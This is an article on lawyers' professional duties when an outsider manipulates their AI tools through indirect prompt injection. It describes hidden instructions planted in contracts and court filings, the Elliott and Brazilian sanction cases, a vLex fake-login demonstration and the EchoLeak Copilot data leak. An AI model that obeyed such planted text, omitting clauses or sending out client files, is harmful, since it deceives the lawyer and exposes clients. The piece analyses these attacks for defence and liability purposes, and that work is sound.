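# Professional responsibility when a lawyer's AI tool is manipulated by a third party

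## How an outsider can misdirect a lawyer's AI tool, and who judges the lawyer

Professional responsibility covers the duties that lawyers owe to clients, courts and the public, and the proceedings that enforce them. Lawyers now use AI tools to find case law, summarise long records, review contracts, sort email and take down the facts from new clients, and the same duties apply to that work. An outsider can plant instructions in a document that the tool will read, and the tool may follow them instead of the lawyer's. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A tool that has followed an outsider's instructions is a subverted tool, and the lawyer who relied on it may have to answer for a slanted summary, a leaked file or a payment sent to a thief.

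### Tools that write and tools that act

Most of these products use a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The simplest tools only produce text. The lawyer supplies a lease and a question, the tool returns a memo, and nothing further happens until the lawyer uses it.

An AI agent can also take actions, such as searching the firm's files, sending email or changing a calendar entry. In June 2026, LLRX, an online journal of law and technology, described the agents that vendors were promising to law firms. Different agents would watch court dockets and flag filing deadlines, pick out communications protected by attorney-client privilege, bring in new clients, or tidy the inbox. An inbox agent has to process whatever strangers send, has access to client correspondence, and can send messages. In LLRX's view, current safeguards cannot reliably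 make that combination secure. A lawyer using a tool that only writes has a chance to notice something odd before it does any harm, but an agent may send an email before the lawyer sees it.

### Why planted instructions work

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, a hacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs them. Developers learned to stop this by keeping commands and data separate, so that the database never treats a customer's surname as a command.

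A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's standing instructions, the lawyer's request and the document as a single stream of text, and predicts what should come next. If part of the document looks like an instruction, the model may respond as though the lawyer had given it.

Developers can try to detect hostile text, train models to prioritise the user's instructions, or mark the document as material to be analysed. David C objects that these defences impose a distinction between instructions and material to be analysed that the underlying technology lacks, so they make a successful attack less likely but cannot rule it out. Filters that look for known phrases are especially weak because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly. David C recommends treating the model as "inherently confusable" and restricting what it can do, on the assumption that some attacks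 will succeed. For an agent, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the mailbox and files the agent can use.

LLRX quantifies the risk that some attacks will succeed. If each hostile attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With defences that stop 9,999 attempts in 10,000 (*p* = 0.0001), that chance is about 63 percent over 10,000 attempts. With defences that stop 99 in 100, it reaches the same level after only 100 attempts. These assumptions are generous to the argument, because *n* counts only hostile documents, no firm knows its own *n*, and attempts that reuse one trick are hardly independent. Still, a lawyer can learn little from a vendor's high blocking rate without asking how many attempts the tool will face and what it could do when one succeeds.

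### A contract draft from the other side

Suppose a lawyer acts for the buyer of a small manufacturing company. The seller's side emails a revised purchase agreement containing a note in white type on a white page. The note instructs any AI system reviewing the document to call the indemnity clause standard and to leave a new cap on the seller's liability out of any summary. The lawyer asks the tool to list every change that hurts the buyer. The tool describes eleven changes correctly but omits the cap. The lawyer advises the buyer on those eleven, and the buyer signs.

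If the same lawyer used an agent with access to the mailbox, the note could direct the agent to find the buyer's emails about the highest price it would pay and attach them to the message returning the marked-up draft.

White type is only one method. LLRX points out that the attacker need not hide the instruction, since visible prose, metadata or an old email quoted at the bottom of a new one will also reach the model. The British government's guidance *AI Insights* (2026) also describes attacks through images attached to emails. Images need special processing before a model can use them, and the attacker hopes that this step is poorly defended.

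People easily confuse this event with two more familiar ones. The first is hallucination, in which a model invents something, typically a court case, with no outsider involved. Lawyers have learned to check the tool's citations and quotations against the originals. That habit would not have saved the buyer, because all eleven items on the list would pass that check. The harm lies in the twelfth item, which is missing from the list and which a lawyer would find only by reading the contract itself or comparing it with the previous draft.

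Indirect prompt injection differs from ordinary hacking, in which an intruder gets into a system with a stolen password or through a software flaw, because the attacker doesn't need to break in. The seller's side sent an attachment that the lawyer was expecting, and the lawyer gave it to the tool. The firm's passwords and encryption may have been working properly. Millendorf (2026), writing for the law firm Foley & Lardner in *Prompt Injection*, counts the attack as hacking in a broad sense because it makes a system behave as it should not, but considers it more like social engineering, which is the manipulation of people into doing what an attacker wants. Flattery and false urgency work on models much as they work on people. The nearest legal precedent is therefore email payment fraud, in which false payment instructions come from a hacked or imitated email account. In both, the outsider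 succeeds by deceiving someone or something the client had reason to rely on.

### The rules that bind the lawyer

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a national professional body with no power to discipline anyone. Its Model Rules of Professional Conduct bind a lawyer only in the form that the lawyer's state has adopted. According to the ABA's list (2018), New Jersey adopted them first, in July 1984, and every state except California had followed by March 2018. California's Supreme Court then approved new rules that took effect that November. They use the ABA's numbering, but many still differ in substance, according to the law firm Hinshaw's alert *California Adopts New Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018). Anyone judging a particular lawyer therefore has to start from the rules of that lawyer's state.

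Six of the Model Rules matter most when an outsider subverts a lawyer's AI tool. *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), a set of training materials from the Association of Corporate Counsel, reprints the ABA's wording of Rules 1.4, 1.6 and 1.15. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers and Supervisory Lawyers* and *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* give one state's text of the two supervision rules.

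- Rule 1.1 (competence): the lawyer must bring the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably requires.
- Rule 1.4 (communication): the lawyer must keep the client reasonably informed and explain enough for the client to make decisions.
- Rule 1.6 (confidentiality): the lawyer must not reveal client information without authority, and must make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access or disclosure.
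- Rule 1.15 (safekeeping property): the lawyer must hold money and property belonging to clients and others separately from the lawyer's own, and safeguard it.
- Rule 5.1 (supervising lawyers): partners and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm's lawyers follow the rules.
- Rule 5.3 (supervising nonlawyers): they must make similar efforts over the conduct of nonlawyers whom the firm employs, retains or works with.

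"Reasonable efforts" appears in three of the six, and it is a standard for judging precautions, not outcomes alone. LLRX's claim that the duty of confidentiality "focuses on the result, not the mechanism" goes too far. Under the second half of Rule 1.6, a leak proves that the precautions failed but not that they were unreasonable, so a lawyer can lose a file without breaking that part of the rule.

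The ABA prints Comments after each rule, and its introductory Scope section describes them as guides to interpretation that add no obligations. Bar committees also publish ethics opinions, which apply the rules to particular situations and are usually advisory. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Opinions* page calls all its types of opinion "advisory only". Under Minnesota's policy, set out in the State Board of Professional Responsibility's *The Legal Force and Effect of Opinions Issued by the State Board* (1972), opinions guide lawyers' conduct but do not bind the state's Supreme Court. So ignoring an advisory opinion on AI does not by itself break a rule. The opinion may still matter a good deal, because a careful lawyer could have known of the risk by the time it was published.

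### Three places where the lawyer may have to answer

The disciplinary authority decides whether the lawyer broke the conduct rules and what should happen to the lawyer's licence. The complaint usually comes from a client, though a judge or another lawyer can also make one. An official called disciplinary counsel then investigates and prosecutes the case. The ABA's *Rule 18* (2020), part of its model procedure for discipline, requires disciplinary counsel to prove misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This standard is higher than the civil test (more likely than not) and lower than the criminal test (beyond reasonable doubt). States vary on the standard they use. Maine's committee rejected the higher standard and kept the civil one, according to the notes to Maine Bar Rules' *Me. Bar. R. 14* (2015).

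Under Rule 18, neither repaying the client nor settling with the person who complained is enough to justify dropping the case. The authority can start proceedings over a breach of a rule without finding a loss. Two provisions in the Scope section help the lawyer. The authority should assess the conduct on the facts as they stood at the time, allowing for the incomplete evidence on which lawyers often have to act, and the sanction should reflect how wilful and serious the violation was.

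A lawyer can be disbarred, suspended, publicly reprimanded or privately admonished. The *American Bar Association Standards for Imposing Lawyer Sanctions*, which Michigan's Supreme Court adopted in 2000, also list probation, restitution, limits on practice and compulsory courses. Washington State's list, in *ELC 13.1 Sanctions and Remedies* (Washington Courts, 2002), is much the same. Without aggravating or mitigating factors, the ABA standards generally call for a reprimand when a lawyer negligently reveals client information and injures the client, and for an admonition when there is little or no actual or potential injury. Disbarment and suspension for a breach of confidence generally apply only when the lawyer knowingly revealed the information, which would rarely be true of a lawyer whose AI tool leaked a file on a stranger's instruction.

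A client who wants compensation sues for malpractice in a civil court. The client must show, on the balance of probabilities, that the lawyer owed a duty of care, fell short of ordinary professional care and so caused a loss. If the client succeeds, the court usually awards damages. Under the Scope section of the conduct rules, a violation "should not itself give rise to a cause of action" and creates no presumption that the lawyer breached a legal duty, but it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the applicable standard of conduct. The Texas rules separate professional discipline from civil liability more firmly. In Legal Ethics Texas' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct*, nothing in the rules should be taken to "augment any substantive legal duty of lawyers".

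The two proceedings can therefore end differently on the same facts. Quinn and Francis (2019) note in *The Interaction Between the Rules of Professional Conduct and Malpractice Actions* that in the District of Columbia, Maryland and Virginia, a sanction does not establish malpractice, nor does a malpractice judgment establish a rule violation. If the evidence makes it only slightly more likely than not that the buyer's lawyer was careless, the buyer can prove breach in civil court, but disciplinary counsel, who must meet the higher standard of proof, fails. If the lawyer was plainly careless but the buyer would have accepted the liability cap anyway, the authority can still discipline the lawyer, while the buyer may recover nothing.

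The remaining forum is the court handling the case in which the lawyer used the tool. The contract review would not normally reach a court, because there is no case, but a brief would. Suppose a research agent processes a web page where an outsider has planted instructions, the agent omits an unfavourable fact from its account, and the lawyer signs a filing that states the opposite. The opposing party can ask for sanctions, or the judge can raise the matter unprompted. In federal court the main instrument is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By signing, a lawyer certifies that the filing's factual and legal contentions have proper support, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances. An honest belief in the tool's output is no defence if a reasonable inquiry would have exposed the error.

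An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions must first serve the motion and give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, which helps a lawyer who discovers the attack and acts quickly. The judge may then order whatever is enough to deter a repetition, including a penalty payable to the court or, on the opponent's motion, some or all of the legal fees the violation caused. Federal courts also have an inherent power to punish abuse of their proceedings, but they generally reserve it for bad faith, which is hard to find in a lawyer whom an outsider has deceived. A judge can also remove a lawyer from the case, though under the Scope section a breach of the conduct rules does not necessarily justify removal. The standard of proof varies among these powers.

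## Establishing what the attack did

Planted text in a document proves that somebody tried to misdirect an AI tool, but not that a tool processed the text or followed it. In the contract example, the buyer's lawyer received a summary that left out the new liability cap, and the draft contained an instruction to omit it. But language models sometimes miss clauses without outside interference, so the summary might have left out the cap anyway. Whoever judges the lawyer has to settle early whether the instruction caused the omission, because being deceived by an attacker raises different questions of fault from relying on a tool that made an ordinary mistake.

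### A hidden message to a Connecticut court

*AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) describes *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* as apparently the first decision to sanction a prompt injection aimed at a US court. Matthew Elliott was suing the company without a lawyer, and a clerk had refused his request for a default. On 24 July 2026 he filed a new motion for default containing invisible instructions for any AI model processing the file to agree with him and work towards reversing the clerk's refusal.

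Accounts of the type size differ. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* gives three points, while Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, give four. The decision, which Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes at length, refers only to "tiny-point type". The difference doesn't matter, because text-extraction software picks up characters of any size.

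Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the docket on paper, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). On 31 July he ordered Elliott to explain himself, warned him about concealed text and set a hearing for 4 August. Elliott then hid more material in another filing and in two more on the morning of the hearing. These later messages were jokes and a video link, with no instructions to a model. Elliott told the judge that the original text was an audit of whether the court was using AI to review his motions.

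The Connecticut courts do not run AI over filings, so the instruction had no effect on any ruling. Spader still sanctioned Elliott on 6 August, writing, "The wrong lies in the attempt." Berman's *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* reproduces this passage and most of the reasoning. A filing addresses both the court and the opposing party, and both must be able to trust that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". Spader compared the hidden text to an ex parte communication, a private approach to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer. Elliott could have raised the court's possible use of AI openly, and Spader treated the decision to hide the instruction as evidence of a malicious purpose.

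Connecticut's new AI rule requires people to verify a tool's output but does not cover tampering with its input. Spader therefore relied on the good-faith certification that every filer makes and on the court's inherent authority over its proceedings.

Elliott told 404 Media that the instruction could have had only two outcomes. Either the court used no AI and nobody would ever find the text, or a tool would encounter it and confirm that the court was using AI. He left out a third possibility, the one he had requested in the text, in which a tool follows the instruction and nobody notices.

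The sanction was mild. Elliott must now file on paper at the clerk's office instead of electronically, but he paid no fine and his case continues. *When the Filing Talks to the Machine* (Kumar and Kumar, 2026) quotes the judge's remark that a first offence might have earned a "no harm, no foul" response. Elliott's persistence after the warning called for a firmer response.

Lee and Wood call the incident harmless in effect, which is fair as far as the court is concerned. But Harris Beach Murtha point out that defence counsel also received the motion, and that lawyers now routinely put an opponent's documents through AI. If defence counsel had done so, the fact that the court did not use AI would not have protected their client.

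### A Brazilian claim that targeted the defence

The Parauapebas case came three months earlier and is closer to the situation of a deceived lawyer. On 12 May 2026 a labour court in the Brazilian state of Pará ruled on an ordinary employment claim worth about R$842,500. In the document that opened the case, the claimant's two lawyers had hidden an instruction for any AI system to answer the claim superficially and leave the attached documents unchallenged, regardless of any other commands.

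Lee and Wood describe this as an attack on the court's AI. The attack's wording also suggests a second target, the defendant's lawyer, whose job is to answer the claim and challenge its documents. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* lists the defendant, the defendant's lawyer and the court as possible users of the targeted tool. Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026) likewise describes the aim as a superficial defence. The defendant never responded to the claim, so the attack had no chance to work on a defence lawyer's tool.

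Brazil's labour courts use an AI system called Galileu. According to a statement from the regional court that developed it, reprinted in the AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), Galileu detected the hidden passage, displayed a prominent alert with the technical details and kept the passage from being processed. The judge then examined the text himself before deciding what to do. Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso bar, credits the court with spotting irregularities in the document and does not mention an alert. The two accounts are compatible if the alert came first, but the developer has an obvious interest in the credit. Sagin also warns against generalising from the case because, judging by public documentation, most Brazilian court systems rely on human review and audit logs, with no filter for hidden text.

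The court jointly fined the two lawyers 10 percent of the amount in dispute, about R$84,250 (US$16,000), and referred them to the bar. Brazil's procedural code normally leaves the punishment of lawyers to the bar. Sagin explains that the judge set this protection aside because it exists to safeguard lawyers' independence in representing clients, which does not include sabotaging the court's work. The client did not have to pay any of the fine, because they lacked the technical knowledge and took no part in the drafting. The judge also held that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not it influenced anyone. He set the fine at half the legal maximum, partly because the text had caused no actual harm.

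More cases followed. In June an appeal judge in Paraíba refused to suspend fines of R$32,800 on another lawyer, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026). The same month, the Rondônia bar provisionally barred a lawyer from practice before the court's formal notice had arrived, according to Rondônia Dinâmica (2026). In July the Paraíba bar suspended two lawyers pending an investigation, according to PB Agora's *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA* (2026), and OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) recorded a sanction in Bahia after Galileu detected another hidden prompt. By October a case had reached the Supreme Federal Court, where Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a defence lawyer R$5,000, according to Maia's *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (2026). The bar suspensions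 are precautionary, not findings of guilt.

### When a lawyer plants the text

An American lawyer who did what Elliott did would also face discipline. Bush and Gray list Model Rules 3.3 (candour to the court), 3.4 (fairness to the opposing party and counsel) and 8.4(d) (conduct that prejudices the administration of justice), along with sanctions under Rule 11 and the court's inherent authority.

Some of these rules fit hidden prompts better than others. Rule 3.3 forbids knowingly making false statements of fact or law to a court, and a command such as "agree with this motion" is not obviously either. Rule 3.4(c), which forbids knowingly disobeying a court's rules, applies more easily if the lawyer has broken a good-faith certification like Connecticut's. Rule 8.4(c), on dishonesty and deceit, fits better still because it covers deception whether the hidden text is a statement or a command.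 Rule 8.4(a) covers attempts to break the rules, so a lawyer could not defend the conduct by showing that no tool processed the text.

Rule 3.3 does not apply outside court. If the seller's lawyer in the contract example planted the note about the liability cap, the main charge would be deceit under Rule 8.4(c). If the seller wrote the note and the lawyer knowingly forwarded it, the lawyer would have assisted the deceit. The conduct rules do not bind the seller, though Bush and Gray note that fraud or computer-access law may still apply.

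A lawyer can also pass on hidden text unknowingly, in a client's draft or an old template. Spader's inference from concealment to bad purpose holds for the person who hid the text, but it is much weaker for a lawyer who only forwarded the file. Disciplinary counsel would need evidence of what that lawyer knew.

The client may suffer more than the lawyer. Bush and Gray explain that in patent work, the US Patent and Trademark Office can strike a paper, end the proceedings and refer the lawyer for discipline. A court may later hold the patent unenforceable if the challenger proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that the applicant specifically intended to deceive the office and that the office would not have granted the patent without the deception.

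### Tools that could do more than summarise

In December 2025, according to Lee and Wood, researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed that hidden text could manipulate Vincent, the AI assistant in vLex, a legal research platform that serves more than 200,000 law firms, bar associations and governments. The researchers hid text in a document and asked Vincent to extract the document's quotations. Vincent's answer included the attacker's web address, and a fake vLex login page appeared over the chat window. A password entered there would have gone to the attacker. The researchers found that more complex attacks were also possible, including data theft that required no click by the user. vLex fixed the flaw after they reported it.

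The login page appeared because Vincent's interface displayed whatever the model produced, including web content. In a tool that showed only plain text, the same hidden text would have produced a strange line in a memo.

A 2025 flaw known as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, required even less of the user. Bush and Gray cite reports that a malicious email caused Copilot to silently send out data from connected business services. They attribute the danger to a combination that security researchers call the "lethal trifecta": the tool has access to sensitive data, takes in content from strangers, and can send information out. Removing any one of these can prevent the worst leaks. A law firm's inbox agent that can also search client files has all three by design.

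### Screening and capability

Lee and Wood sort the Connecticut, Brazilian and vLex incidents by screening (whether anything inspects the document before the model processes it) and capability (what the model may do with its output). The Copilot flaw fits the same scheme.

| Case | Screening | What the tool could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott, July 2026 | None at the court, which used no AI on filings | Nothing, since the court had no such tool | The judge found the text on paper |
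| Parauapebas, May 2026 | Galileu flagged and blocked the text | Assist a judge, who had to review its output | The judge fined the lawyers who planted it |
| Vincent AI, December 2025 | Nothing that stopped the text | Display web content to the user, including a false login page | Researchers demonstrated the attack; vLex fixed the flaw |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Nothing that stopped the email | Draw on connected business data and send it out | Reported silent leak of data |

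Screening mainly affects how likely an attack is to succeed, while the tool's capabilities mainly affect how much damage the attack can do. A firm can therefore be careless about either one. A lawyer who uses an unscreened tool to summarise public court opinions risks a bad summary. If a firm gives a well-screened agent access to every client's correspondence, failures should be rare, but one could do great damage.

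Lee and Wood claim that only these two respects separate the incidents, but the incidents also seem to differ in whether the harm depended on someone's decision. In the Vincent attack, the user had to type a password into the false page. The buyer's lawyer had to accept the summary and advise on it. The reported Copilot leak needed no comparable decision. This may be a detail to a security engineer, but someone judging a lawyer needs to know whether the lawyer had a chance to stop the harm, and what the lawyer could see at the time.

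It also matters whether the lawyer could see the warning that screening produced. Galileu showed its alert to the user. A lawyer has received no warning if the vendor's filter only records it in a log that no lawyer can open. The case against the lawyer is much stronger if the warning appeared on screen and the lawyer clicked past it. Lee and Wood suggest asking vendors what they strip from an uploaded file, what they flag, and where the customer can find the flag later, and the answers will matter just as much after an incident.

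### Whether the model obeyed

Some models recognise hidden instructions and disregard them. 404 Media put Elliott's motion into ChatGPT and asked for a ruling, and ChatGPT rejected the motion. When the reporters then asked about a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. Techdirt mentions tests by lawyers in which some models detected the hidden instructions and others did not.

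These trials were informal and do not yield a success rate. A usable rate has to specify the model version, the product around it, the kind of document, what counted as success, how many attempts the attacker could make, and whether the attacker could revise the text after each failure. Even a carefully measured rate describes a population of attacks, so a disciplinary panel cannot determine from it whether the tool followed the note in a particular case.

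The tool's own explanation is not much help either. ChatGPT's statement that it had ignored the text was also generated output, and a model can produce a plausible account of its reasoning that does not match what drove the answer. ChatGPT told the reporters about the hidden text only when they asked about it. A lawyer who asked only for a ruling or a summary might have had no hint that anything was wrong.

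A better test is for an expert to repeat the buyer's request many times on the same model version with the same settings, first using the draft as received and then a copy without the planted note. Suppose the tool omits the liability cap in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 1 of 20 without it. If the note never makes an omission less likely, the share of omissions it explains is (*a* − *b*) / *a*, where *a* is the omission rate with the note and *b* is the rate without it. Here that is (0.90 − 0.05) / 0.90, or about 94 percent. If the tool instead omits the cap in 9 of 20 runs with the note and 8 of 20 without it, the share is about 11 percent, and ordinary error is the more likely explanation.

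Twenty runs leave a wide margin of error, and an expert would want more. The comparison also depends on access to the product as it was at the time of the attack. If the vendor has since replaced the model or fixed the flaw, as vLex did, a test of the current version may show nothing about what happened then.

This evidence matters most in a malpractice suit, where the parties will dispute each step from the note to the missing cap to the signed contract. A disciplinary authority, by contrast, can find that a lawyer failed to take reasonable precautions even if the planted text had no effect.

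### What an investigator needs

The investigator should start with the source document, exactly as the lawyer received it, and the email or download record that shows where it came from. Printing or converting a file can destroy hidden text. Sagin therefore advises lawyers who suspect manipulation to keep the original unconverted and ask the court for an expert examination.

Copying the whole document into a plain text editor will often reveal text that the eye misses. Bush and Gray recommend comparing the visible pages with the extracted text, but caution that a mismatch is only a reason to look closer. Many files contain legitimate invisible text from scanning or from accessibility features for blind readers. The investigator has to find an instruction and then work out who could have put it there.

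Logs can show whether the instruction went any further. Useful logs record the lawyer's request, the text the tool extracted from the file, the model version, the output, any warning and every action the tool took. Legal commentators disagree about the extraction step. Harris Beach Murtha, like Bush and Gray, writes that optical character recognition, which converts an image of a page into text, will pick up white-on-white type. Sagin replies that recognition software working only from the image cannot capture text that is invisible there. He is right about that case, but he adds that most tools take the file's stored text directly when there is any, and that text includes everything, visible or not. So the investigator has to find out which method the tool used on this file.

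The next step is to establish which folders and mailboxes the tool had permission to open on the day of the attack, and where it could send information. If the buyer's lawyer used a tool with no access to email, the tool cannot have leaked the emails about the buyer's highest price. If the tool had access and the logs are incomplete, the permissions show the most the attacker could have obtained. Current settings are a poor substitute because a firm will usually tighten them as soon as it discovers the problem.

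The investigator also has to establish who approved each step. A partner may have chosen the tool, an IT manager may have connected it to the mailbox, an associate may have uploaded the seller's draft, and someone may have clicked "send" on the agent's reply. These distinctions matter under the supervision rules because the associate may have followed a firm policy that a partner should never have adopted. A recorded click doesn't prove that the person who approved the reply had a real chance to catch the leak, since the approval screen may have displayed the reply but not the attachments.

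The vendor holds much of this material, and some of it may be deleted on a schedule. Bush and Gray advise firms to have an incident plan that covers preserving prompts and logs. Without those records, the buyer may be unable to prove that the note caused the omission, and the lawyer may be unable to disprove it.

### No direct precedent yet

As of early December 2026, no published disciplinary or malpractice ruling appears to have gone against a lawyer because an outsider manipulated the lawyer's own AI tool. Elliott and the Brazilian fines concern people who planted text or were accused of planting it. Bush and Gray argue that the main exposure for in-house lawyers is "on the reading side", but they cite no case in which a lawyer has faced consequences for it. They say only that a failure to screen inputs or verify important outputs "may implicate" the rules on competence and supervision.

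The closest judicial statement comes from Elliott, where Spader warned that an opponent's production, a witness statement or an expert report could corrupt a tool's output. Alston & Bird highlight his view that lawyers and self-represented parties have an obligation "to know and to review what they feed into these systems". This was advice to the profession, not a holding, because no lawyer in the case had relied on a manipulated tool. The decision is an unpublished trial court ruling and does not bind any disciplinary authority. Still, a complainant's lawyer will certainly quote the warning, and a lawyer whose tool fails after August 2026 will find it harder to call the risk unforeseeable.

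The lack of rulings is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. As Bush and Gray observe, a compromised summary may look accurate, so the lawyer and client may never discover the attack. When they do, the firm may settle quietly, and the mildest disciplinary outcomes are often private.

For now, the nearest American cases about a lawyer's reliance on AI involve invented citations. Spader contrasted Elliott's deliberate conduct with *Tov Realty v. Suarez*, in which the Connecticut Supreme Court had sanctioned a lawyer two months earlier over AI-fabricated citations. Spader treated that lawyer's fault as negligence. Kumar and Kumar also classify *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case about fictitious ChatGPT citations, as negligence, which understates the lawyers' fault. The judge in *Mata* found bad faith, largely because of what the lawyers did after others had questioned whether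 the cases existed.

Both decisions show that a court will hold a lawyer responsible for work that a machine got wrong. They give less guidance on how much checking is enough when an outsider has interfered. Looking up citations would not have exposed the missing liability cap, so a negligence claim by the buyer would have to rest on the lawyer's failure to read the draft.

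## Was the lawyer competent to use the tool?

The buyer's lawyer may have breached the duty of competence in Rule 1.1 twice, first by choosing an AI tool for contract review without knowing that it could follow instructions written in a contract, and then by advising the buyer from the tool's list without reading the draft. A lawyer could commit either failure without the other. For example, one who knew nothing about AI might still read every page out of habit, and then the planted note would do no harm.

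Under Comment 8 to Rule 1.1, as the ABA amended it in 2012, lawyers should keep up with changes in practice, including "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". The rule itself doesn't mention technology. Disciplinary counsel would charge a breach of the rule and use the comment to explain what the rule requires.

Lawyers have already faced discipline for using AI incompetently. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025) cites *People v. Crabill*, a 2023 case in which Colorado disciplined a lawyer under its competence and diligence rules. He had filed a motion without checking the citations an AI tool gave him, and some of the cases did not exist.

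### What the ethics opinions add

Most later guidance starts from Formal Opinion 512, which the ABA's ethics committee issued in July 2024. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (Formal Opinion 2026-01) summarises the ABA's position on competence. Lawyers need not become AI engineers, but they need a reasonable understanding of what a tool does and doesn't do, its known limitations and risks, and how its outputs may fail. The last requirement is broad enough to include failures that an outsider causes deliberately.

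Washington's Advisory Opinion 202505 discusses the choice of tool in more detail. It cites the ABA's 2021 advice to turn off the listening feature on smart speakers that listen for commands by default, because the vendor could overhear confidential conversations. The same reasoning would apply to an AI assistant that opens web pages or attachments by default. The lawyer must also judge whether the tool suits the task, and should get technical help with questions beyond the lawyer's training. The Washington State Bar Association approvingly quotes a writer on legal technology who says competence "does not mean perfection, expertise, or paranoia".

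In Alabama, a lawyer who picks an AI tool without evaluating its accuracy or data-retention policies may have breached the duty of competence under Rule 1.1 before the tool produces anything. The Alabama State Bar also recommends that lawyers record which tool they used, when they used it, what they asked, what it produced, and how they checked the output. A human should complete a documented review before an AI agent takes any action on a client matter.

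Under the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), competence requires a lawyer to reasonably understand a system's capabilities, data sources, limitations and material risks before deploying it, and afterwards to review, verify and correct its output using independent judgment. The lawyer must also know the system's "common failure modes" and reassess it periodically, because vendors change their models, and again when using it for a new kind of legal task. The more a system does on its own, the more oversight it needs. The guidance expressly requires lawyers to do more than catch hallucinations. Its list of bad outputs includes incomplete ones, and the buyer's summary was incomplete.

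California may also put some of this into the official comments to its rules. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) report in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* that the state's Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider doing so, and to address agents, in an August 2025 letter. The bar's ethics committee then released draft comments to six rules, including Rule 1.1, for public comment until 4 May 2026. The first draft of the comment on competence would require lawyers to review and verify "any output generated by the technology" that they use in representing a client (reproduced in Dent (2026), *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*).

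The committee then revised its proposals, and on 22 June Montgomery (2026) announced a second round of comment in *Public Comment Sought on Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct*. They were still only proposals on 6 August, when a Los Angeles lawyer, Morris (2026), made a further submission, *Supplemental Public Comment*. Mohebbi and Brewer note that the Supreme Court would have to adopt any rule change. By contrast, the bar's trustees approved the Practical Guidance in May, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence*. A complainant can therefore cite the guidance against a California lawyer, but should not cite the draft comments as though they were in force.

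### What the guidance leaves out

The Alabama opinion, California's Practical Guidance and the Washington opinion's sections on competence, diligence and confidentiality do not mention prompt injection, hidden text or instructions from an outsider. The only outsiders they mention are people who might steal stored data. The Washington opinion warns that public AI tools may be poorly protected against "cyber threats or data breaches", and California's guidance warns that a product may store or transmit information insecurely. A firm could satisfy itself on both points and still have a tool that follows the instructions in the seller's note.

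Alabama's glossary defines a prompt as the instruction or question "a user types into an AI system", which leaves out the prompts a third party writes to carry out the attack. The opinion's comparison of ordinary tools with agents also omits deliberate manipulation. It lists only accidental risks, giving hallucination for ordinary tools and "unsupervised errors" for agents.

The Alabama State Bar comes closest to addressing third-party instructions when it reproduces ten proposed commandments for legal AI agents from an article by Steven Cordero of the law firm Akerman. Under the first, an agent "shall only accept prompts from the attorney". This is the right design goal, but the technology cannot yet guarantee it, for the reason David C gives. The Bar cautions that built-in values will not ensure compliance and that lawyers must supervise, but it doesn't explain that a third party may be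 giving the agent instructions.

The body of Opinion 512 does not discuss planted instructions, but one of its last footnotes cites MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023), which clearly describes the attack, including the version in which the instructions arrive by email. Few practising lawyers will have followed that footnote, but the citation makes it harder for a lawyer to argue that the profession had no warning at all.

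Internet for Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) lists guidance from sixteen states and jurisdictions besides California, all of which tells lawyers to understand the technology, keep client secrets out of public models, and verify the output. A lawyer facing discipline could argue that if bar committees advised by AI specialists wrote about agents in 2026 without mentioning the attack, it's hard to say that every sole practitioner should have known about it. But the opinions also tell lawyers to learn a tool's material risks for themselves, and none claims to list them all. On balance, the omission should help a lawyer who used a simple summarising tool, particularly where disciplinary counsel must bring clear and convincing evidence. It should help much less if the lawyer gave an agent control of a mailbox, because the same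 guidance tells lawyers to study autonomous tools more closely.

### Checking the output can miss a manipulated input

Connecticut's filing rule shows how a focus on output works in practice. The state's judges issued it on 23 June 2026 (Steele, 2026, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). Anyone who uses generative AI on a court document must "independently verify all citations, legal authorities or evidence produced by generative AI" (quoted in Shattuck, Nelson and Nemiroff, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Connecticut Family Law in 2026*). If they fail to do so, a party can lose the case through a nonsuit (dismissal of the plaintiff's claim) or a default judgment.

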